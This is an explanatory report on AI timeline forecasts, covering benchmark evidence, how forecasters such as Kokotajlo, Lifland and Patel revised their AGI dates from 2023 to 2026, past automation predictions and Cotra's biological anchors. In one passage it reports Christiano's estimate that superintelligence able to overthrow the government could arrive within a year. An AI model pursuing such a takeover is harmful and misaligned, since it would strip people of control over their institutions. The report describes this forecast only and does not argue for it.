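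According to MIT Sloan's account of another paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, decisions that people still make themselves cause similar delays in the later stages. Mert Demirer, one of the researchers, recommends finding out where staff lose the most time and using AI there.

These findings also bear on Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code as they used to. Merged code has passed whatever review the company requires, so the amount merged is better evidence than the number of lines written. It still doesn't show how much more work the contributors finished.

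### What each side concludes

People with short timelines think these results show only a fairly brief delay. The best agent could do 2.5% of freelance projects in October 2025 and 15.8% by the following June. If the odds of success kept growing at that rate, the best agent would match the freelancer on half the projects in early 2027 and on 90% by that autumn. This forecast is crude, because the setup improved along with the models and the last projects may be the hardest, but it can be checked soon. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had AI try his own job. It failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

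Sceptics think models do well on problems somebody has already defined, but much less well when they have to define the problem themselves. Brand and Burnham think that even models with perfect scores on the three benchmarks would mostly change how people work, with less time spent producing things and more spent delegating and checking. On this view, an accountant in 2030 may have AI do nearly all her bookkeeping and still work full-time. Mantas Mazeika, who led the Remote Labor Index, was more open to either outcome. He told Tech Brew (2025) that agents couldn't automate people's jobs yet but that "things could look very different in five years".

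The short forecasts would look doubtful if, by the end of 2027, models had nearly perfect benchmark scores but Epoch AI still had to send back most of their work, or the Remote Labor Index had stalled at, say, 30%. A new randomised trial that found only a small speedup with the models of late 2026 would count against these forecasts sooner, because the AI Futures Project assumes in its forecast that programmers at AI companies already work much faster with AI.

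The sceptics would have to reconsider if an agent with a new employee's access could work at an unfamiliar firm for several months, learn how things are done there, and make so few mistakes that its manager stopped checking its work. Chen and Stratton's measure could give an earlier sign. If firms with coding agents began to finish far more issues without adding reviewers, the models would be getting better at the parts of the job that tests leave out. A higher score on another self-contained test shouldn't change the sceptics' view much.

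## How forecasts moved as new models came out, 2023 to 2026

Forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023, pushed many of them later during 2025 and moved them earlier again in 2026. New models prompted some of these revisions. Others came from corrected calculations, arguments between colleagues and, in one case, a change in what the forecast covered.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have left the fullest record, because they publish their dates often and have dug out their old ones. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median years for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These are the main entries, with the April 2026 update added:

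| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 years |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | 4 years |

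The early entries are rough. Lifland's 2060, for instance, is another forecaster's estimate that he more or less shared at the time.

### GPT-4 and the revisions of 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's language models, used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, he announced that he had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". The two ranges don't overlap. The first was probably too narrow, because a few impressive products are hardly enough to rule out everything a forecaster had thought likely.

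That July, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, told a US Senate committee that human-level AI might come within a few years or decades. Researchers had once expected it to take decades or centuries. The blog Planned Obsolescence quotes Bengio as saying that ChatGPT had surprised him "and many others". It also quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He had expected anything like a human mind to be "hundreds of years" away, and now spoke of the "terror of an oncoming tsunami", but he gave no new date.

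On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system fell from about 2040 in late 2022 to the early 2030s by spring 2023. It then hardly moved, and was about 2031 at the end of 2024. The system must also be able to assemble a model car, so a forecast for office work alone would probably be earlier. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also moved earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

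Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2027 in December 2022, when he was working at OpenAI and the public had not yet seen GPT-4. He kept it at 2027 for two years. In November 2023 he also gave 2027 as his median for when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Lifland's date moved twelve years earlier between mid-2022 and January 2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, but he suspects that GPT-4 was part of the reason.

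### Talk of a plateau, and the reasoning models

In October 2023 Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that generative AI had reached a plateau and that GPT-5 would probably not be much better than GPT-4. He added that many people at OpenAI disagreed and that he might be wrong.

The idea that AI progress was slowing came back in November 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that AI companies were getting smaller gains from larger pretraining runs. By then OpenAI had already released o1, which got better answers by reasoning for longer. In December it announced o3, which solved about a quarter of the problems on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics on which earlier models had solved about 2%. The reports may well have been right about pretraining, but they were a poor forecast for AI in general.

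Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved closer together that winter. Lifland went from 2035 to 2032, partly because models had scored higher than he expected on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Kokotajlo went from 2027 to 2028. He was convinced by Lifland's argument that a model with a high benchmark score would still have several gaps to close before it could do real work. He also suspected that the slowdown in pretraining had shaped his intuitions. The gap between their forecasts fell from eight years in mid-2024 to three in April 2025.

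### GPT-5 and the longer dates of 2025

GPT-5 disappointed many people when it came out in August 2025, because they had already seen most of the improvement since GPT-4 in o1 and o3. The total gain over GPT-4 was still huge, as METR puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 5 minutes and GPT-5's at over two hours.

Some of the longer timelines published in 2025 came before this disappointment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out his in June, two months before GPT-5 was released. He greatly admired o3's reasoning, but he had also spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast, and rated them five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts (Patel, 2025). A human editor would have improved with practice, but the models did not retain his preferences from one session to the next. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one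 mistake and giving written notes to the next.

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email. He also gave even odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He thought that if progress stopped altogether, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

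Lifland's move from 2031 to 2033 also came before GPT-5, in July, after corrections to the group's model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced programmers down. Kokotajlo's move to the end of 2029 does have a link to GPT-5, because he made it in August after talking to Ryan Greenblatt, who had just lengthened his own timelines in a post about GPT-5 and the rest of that year's progress.

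Andrej Karpathy's forecast of a "decade of agents" drew the most attention. Roytburg (2025) wrote in Fortune that his October interview had "sent shockwaves through the tech world". In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked him why it would take ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about fifteen years of watching predictions succeed or fail. The problems seemed to him solvable but hard, and "it just feels like a decade to me". He said agents could not yet do an employee's work because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. He had also seen people try to build agents too early. At OpenAI he had worked on one that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, because he wanted "something like an accountant" rather than another AI that played games, but it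 failed because it had no language model underneath.

Karpathy was answering people who had called 2025 "the year of agents", and he had given no earlier forecast, so the interview doesn't show that GPT-5 changed his mind. Patel's date hardly changed. In December, he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years, a range centred close to his earlier date of 2032. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces his new argument. AI companies were paying to train models in particular skills, such as building financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this spending would be pointless if the companies expected models to learn such skills on the job before long.

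Newspapers made the change look bigger than it was. When the AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of 2025, several compared the model's median date with 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast. A forecast's median is later than its most likely year when it gives substantial probability to much later dates, and Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. Some articles also attributed Lifland's later date to Kokotajlo because the project's website displayed that date by default.

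### The return to shorter dates in 2026

Within months of those articles, the dates were coming forward again. These are the two men's medians for an automated coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In January Kokotajlo expected to wait almost four years, but in August he expected only fifteen months. He and his colleagues cited Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's faster trend, and gave a little weight to AI company researchers who had stuck to even earlier dates. They also cited the success of coding agents. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release. Karpathy wrote in January that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding himself in November to leaving about 80% to agents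 in December.

The August dates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The AI Futures Project had implied that its earlier forecasts allowed for delays such as government intervention, although some of its forecasters were assuming none. From August onwards, every forecast assumes that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. This change alone would give an earlier date for a forecaster who had been allowing for delays.

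LEAP's panel changed its mind less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in summer 2025 and spring 2026 how much AI would matter to society by 2040. They answered on forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10.

| Group | Mean, summer 2025 | Mean, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
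| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that. The level each person thought most likely shifted more clearly. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and that answer replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common choice among superforecasters.

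These changes are better evidence that people changed their minds than ESPAI's are, because the same people answered both surveys, while ESPAI has different respondents each time. But two surveys nine months apart can't show whether the panel lost confidence after GPT-5 and then regained it. The spring survey also came before the year's biggest revisions.

### Mathematics and METR's report, autumn 2026

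In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes revising his own forecast. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 plausible. A major reason was AI's results in mathematics. In 2023, he recalls, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 a model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics.

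Mathematics is very unlike accounting, because a proof is either right or wrong. Patel's argument connects the two indirectly, through AI research, which he thinks resembles the kind of mathematics that models are good at. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, and it can find out by trying it. Models that test ideas tirelessly and combine methods from distant fields could therefore speed up AI development without inventing any new theory. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI companies need these abilities much less than mathematicians do.

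Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still calls it "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar jobs, because it can't learn as people do. But he now expects automated researchers to remove such obstacles quickly. Kokotajlo had made this argument to him in June 2025, in a comment on the essay about the saxophone. Once AI automates AI research, Kokotajlo wrote, advances that seem due in 2032 will arrive within the same year. Patel seems to have accepted the argument about seventeen months later, when he could see AI making discoveries.

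METR's report on Anthropic mattered more to the AI Futures Project than the mathematics did. Before the report, Kokotajlo gave even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues all now expect one in 2027. Lifland's forecast changed more than Kokotajlo's. In August, his median for an automated coder, which should be easier to build, was January 2030, so his forecast for a superhuman researcher moved at least two years earlier in under three months.

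Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, also expects powerful AI much sooner than he did in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development. In October 2023, Christiano told Patel that AI of roughly that power had a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

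Other people saw the same progress and kept their views. Lambert (2026) agrees in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't dramatically change the nature of the models.

### Catching up or overreacting?

It is too early to know which dates are right, but the pattern of revisions is some evidence of how well forecasters respond to news. A good forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict, because her current forecast already reflects any information that would help others predict it. Lifland's date moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. Someone who had noticed the pattern halfway through could have anticipated the later revisions. This looks like underreaction, and a likely cause,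 by his account, is that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who already believed in them were more likely to go into AI safety.

Kokotajlo's dates look more like overreaction, since he went from 2027 to the end of 2030 and most of the way back in under two years. A rough way to check whether he moved too much is to compare the sum of the squared changes in his expected date with the fall in the variance of his forecast. If a forecaster uses evidence well, the two should be equal on average.

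From January 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 years, then earlier by 1.5. The group's November forecast, a 35–65% chance before 2028, suggests a further move of about 1.5 years. The squares of these moves add up to roughly 8, which should on average match the fall in the variance of his forecast. That would be normal if his standard deviation had started at 4 years (a variance of 16) and had since fallen to about 2.8 (a variance of 8). If it had started at about 2 years (a variance of 4), he moved too much. The rule strictly applies to means, not medians, and one person's record is a tiny sample. He has always said he is very uncertain, so the changes of direction don't prove that he overreacted.

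The case against the November revisions is stronger, and part of it comes from Tadepalli, who had written an explainer largely agreeing with METR's report but then grew uncomfortable with it. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only AI research. People whose long timelines rest on the difficulty of getting from automating AI research to automating all other work have therefore learned nothing new about that difficulty.

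He also thinks Anthropic has probably given its more productive researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speedup. If that power had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast even with no extra help from AI. And he cites a survey in which OpenAI's typical researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By his calculation that implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, whereas his own explainer had needed 7 times to account for METR's result. (The OpenAI figure leaves out whatever speedup GPT-5.2 already gave.)

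More evidence against short dates appeared the same month. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Tadepalli calls people's revisions to their forecasts "suspiciously asymmetric", and it is hard to find anyone who moved their date later because of figures like these.

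Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, worries that some people are overreacting but thinks many are revising their views months later than they should have. AI companies had already published much of the evidence. In September, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading over 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

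Both complaints seem fair, but they apply to different parts of the forecast. Todd found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months, so earlier dates for automated coding and research were probably overdue. People are most likely to have overreacted when they reasoned from research to accounting, because a proof or a faster laboratory doesn't show that a model can learn how a particular firm keeps its books.

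### Whether the forecasters have come closer together

The forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, have nearly converged. Their AGI forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021, and both now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They share data, a model and an office culture, so their agreement is weak evidence about other forecasters' views.

On LEAP's panel, the gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 levels to 0.81.

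Specialists still disagree widely. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI research will take off and produce superintelligence within three years, and Kokotajlo gives over 50%, a smaller gap than their medians suggest. They agreed that either probability was high enough to make a serious plan necessary.

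Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated that year. If it isn't, he will have to push his date back again, but his forecast won't have been badly wrong, since he gave it only slightly better than even odds.

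## How earlier predictions of machines replacing workers turned out

Most of the forecasts described so far are for dates still in the future, but older predictions that machines would replace workers have had more time to be proved wrong. Some were wrong because the machine came later than predicted or not at all, which is a reason to doubt forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Others were wrong because people kept their jobs even after a capable machine arrived, which is a reason to doubt only forecasts of job losses.

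### Herbert Simon and the poll of 1972

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the sentence to his 1965 book on automation, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960. The deadline was 1980, or 1985 if counted from the book. By the mid-1980s the most successful AI programs were "expert systems", each built for one narrow purpose. One, R1, configured orders for new computers and saved its owner an estimated $40 million a year, but it could do no other office work.

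Simon's predictions about jobs held up better. In the same passage, he argued that even if machines could do everything, people would keep the work in which the machines' lead was smallest. If a machine does an accountant's bookkeeping twenty times as fast as she does but makes her phone calls only twice as fast, her employer gains by giving the machine the bookkeeping and leaving her the calls, as long as machine time is scarce. Simon expected people to keep work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving, and work that involved dealing with others face to face.

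His book also argued that new technology should raise average wages if machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as Digitopoly's *An Old Result on Automation and Wages* (2019) points out. When the economist Robert Heilbroner criticised the book, Simon replied in The New York Review of Books that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technical change. The accountant's wages could still fall while the average rises, and if machine time becomes almost free, her employer may pay her very little for the calls.

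Simon and his colleagues expected capable machines too soon partly because many of them thought that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, explained that this view overlooked the difficulty of everyday errands. He wrote that the computer that guided Apollo to the Moon had an easier task than a robot sent to the tobacconist's, which might find the stairs blocked or the front door locked. People don't notice how hard such errands are because they are so good at them.

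Donald Michie also published a poll, taken in 1972, of when 67 British and American computer scientists expected computers to show adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said longer. (Some later papers give lower percentages, but those are probably numbers of people.) By 1992, the first group had turned out to be wrong. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that year, but few people would say it had an adult's intelligence, so the median answer was also too early, though not absurdly so.

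The poll contradicts the common claim that early AI researchers were all wildly optimistic. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that most later surveys gave 30 to 40 years, so the computer scientists of 1972 were more cautious than their successors. But they seem to have had only five answers to choose from, and someone who thought 35 years likely may have rounded up to 50.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

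The most cited study of such predictions is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It started from a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions they judged to be by experts with the 33 they judged to be by non-experts.

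Armstrong and Sotala found that 34% of experts' predictions and 39% of non-experts' put AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts' predictions were no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

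The finding about experts came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the database never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala used a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

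AI Impacts later removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, added some others, and sorted the resulting 65 predictions by the forecaster's field. For predictions made since 2000, its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median date of 2033 among people working on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers and 2101 among people outside both AI and futurism. These differences don't show which group is right, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

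The collection is also a poor sample of what researchers thought. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of it came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists and one blogger's interviews. AI Impacts found that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with striking views are more eager to publish them.

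### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Machine-learning researchers at a workshop had labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing those they were most confident about. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend these labels to about 700 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each required. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations that the model rated at least 70% likely to be automatable.

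The study forecast what machines would be able to do. It described these jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", as quoted in a presentation by the research project Technequality. It didn't predict how many employers would automate them, how many new jobs would appear or what would happen to unemployment. Frey has said the study did not mean the end of work, according to the encyclopaedia article *Carl Benedikt Frey*.

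Many readers took it as a forecast of job losses anyway. ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) describes it as predicting that 47% of jobs "would likely be eliminated" within 20 years, and declares that prediction wrong after nine years. Handel's *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (2026) also argues against the idea of mass job loss. Such evidence is a good answer to people who quoted the 47% as a forecast of unemployment, but it can't refute a claim about what would be technically possible by about 2033.

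The study's own weakness is that its results all depend on the 70 labels. If the workshop called an occupation automatable when machines could do only most of its tasks, the mistake carried over to hundreds of similar occupations. The model gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of being automatable and developers of application software only 4%. So far AI has automated more of the work in programming than in accounting, at least at the leading AI companies, and the US has more accountants than it did in 2013.

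### Radiologists and drivers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. According to the newsletter DoDataThings, radiologists now widely use AI to read more scans, and none has lost a job to it. Nobody could verify the claim about jobs, and the newsletter also dates Mustafa Suleyman's 18-month forecast a year too early. But demand for radiologists has clearly grown. In 2025 US hospitals offered a record of about 1,200 radiology training places, and radiologists earned an average of around $520,000, almost 50% more than in 2015.

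Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. Even in image analysis, most AI tools look for particular problems in particular kinds of scan, so part of what he predicted is late. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out some procedures. If they spend half their time reading images and AI halves that part, each patient takes three-quarters as much of their time. If doctors then order a third more scans, hospitals need the same number of radiologists as before.

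Forecasts for self-driving cars were wrong mainly about how soon the technology would be ready. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla launched a small service in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and in 2026 it sells rides with nobody at the wheel in several US cities. Most taxi and lorry drivers still have no driverless competitor on their routes, so the survival of their jobs is weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

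One reason for the delay is that driving has to be extremely reliable. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death on the road. A company relying on road tests alone would need about 240 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that its cars are at least that safe. An hour of faultless driving is impressive, but it is almost no evidence that the cars are that safe.

| Prediction | Deadline | The machine | The job |
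|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: machines able to do any work | 1980 or 1985 | Over 40 years late | Not yet tested |
| Michie's poll, median: adult human intelligence | 2022 | Late | No prediction |
| Frey and Osborne: 47% of US jobs automatable | About 2033 | Still open | No prediction |
| Hinton: AI better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Partly late | Survived and grew |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | 2020 | Late, but running in some cities | Mostly untested |

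### Cotra's biological anchors

The predictions in the table were too early, except for Frey and Osborne's, which is still open. The best-known AI forecast of 2020 may turn out to have been too late. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a model of when AI would be able to transform the economy. In outline, it works like this:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Cotra used several "anchors" from biology, including the computation done by a human brain and by all animal brains during evolution, and gave each a weight.
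2. Forecast how much computation developers will be able to use each year, from their spending and the price of chips, and allow for better algorithms that get more out of the same computation.
3. Find the year in which the second quantity reaches the first.

The model's median was in the early 2050s. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. She said the change came mostly from further thought and conversations with other people, not from events.

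*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 reassessment from Astral Codex Ten, attributes the forecast's error mainly to Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Her figures for spending and chip prices were close to what happened, but the measured rate of efficiency improvement was about 200% a year, a tripling. Over ten years, efficiency would grow 14-fold at the assumed rate and 59,000-fold at the measured rate.

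Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She chose a lower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on general intelligence. But matching AlexNet had become easy, which left little room for improvement, while there was much more room at the frontier of AI. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Tom Davidson's later version of the model gives AGI in 2030 when it uses measured growth rates.

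Other critics blame the anchors. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* points out that Cotra estimated how far AI lagged behind the brain in efficiency partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contained little information about AI in 2020. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that averaging several guesses helps only if the method of guessing is sound. Most of the computation counted in the evolution anchor, for example, was done by nematode worms. The reassessment replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. This shows that the evolution anchor had little effect on the forecast, but not that the remaining anchor is right.

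In the comments on the reassessment at Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that even if Cotra had got this input right, she might have adjusted others to reach a respectable date. The reply was that she had little choice, since hardly any other research existed. The suspicion is almost impossible to test, and the same doubt applies to the AI Futures Project's choice of inputs.

It is too early to say that Cotra's forecast of the 2050s was wrong. Measurements have shown that her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low, but the reassessment compares her date with other people's current forecasts. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts still gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it comes this century.

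### How much this record counts against current forecasts

A long list of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because until human-level AI exists, every prediction of its arrival whose date has passed must be wrong. The 15 failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted would have failed whether such an AI arrives in 2030 or never. Some of the most embarrassing predictions may also never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found many other errors in the article.

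Another common complaint is that forecasters always put AI about 30 years away, a pattern Scott Alexander cites as "Platt's law" in *Through a Glass Darkly*. This describes many older predictions fairly well, but not the recent surveys. Researchers in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023.

People with short timelines also reply that the early forecasters had no measured trend to extrapolate. Simon called his own analysis of future occupations "armchair", and Michie wrote that an objective basis for prediction was lacking. Today's forecasters can extrapolate METR's time horizons. But in the 1970s and 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI scientist David Waltz were already extrapolating the growth of computing power, as Cotra did in 2020. Like the AI Futures Project today, they could measure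 how fast a quantity was growing but had to guess how much of it a machine would need. Better data can reduce errors like Cotra's about algorithms, but forecasters would still have to guess how much is needed.

The record should therefore lead anyone to consider a wider range of dates, both earlier and later. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* similarly concludes that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative.

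Radiology is the most useful warning for forecasts of job losses, because hospitals hired more radiologists while AI took over part of their work. It is a weaker guide to what would happen if AI could do nearly all of a job for less than a person costs. Patrick Molgaard's example of photograph developers, whose number halved in five years, is closer to that case.

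## How forecasts about language models turned out

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores and the revenue of AI companies. *AI 2027* and the leaders of those companies are the main exceptions, having predicted faster progress in AI's abilities than has occurred. Very few people made forecasts about jobs that can be checked yet.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 subject experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and the climate, and finished shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. Four of them concern what AI achieved on tests, and these are the probabilities the two groups gave to the results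 that occurred:

| AI's result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Even a well-calibrated group will have some low percentages. If each figure is the chance the group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, its average should be about 50% over many questions, because results should exceed its median forecast about half the time. Both groups averaged well below that. But four questions is a small sample, and all four results came from the same few years of progress in language models, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

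The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and superforecasters expected 32 times as much.

Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's answers was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

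The next questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress over the following year, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. AI Digest found most respondents through its newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, which made them far more bullish than the researchers in ESPAI.

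The table below shows their median forecasts for five benchmarks. The last column is actual progress divided by predicted progress, both measured from the best scores after OpenAI announced its model o3 that December.

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Progress made / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
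| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

The FrontierMath forecast was strikingly close to the result, but luck probably helped. The best score before o3 was 2%, and o3's announcement alone accounted for more than half of the rise to 40%. On Cybench, some respondents thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores for fear of alarming regulators and critics.

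Respondents did much worse at forecasting revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the actual figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same forecast growth to the correct figure gives $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about two-fifths of the miss. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

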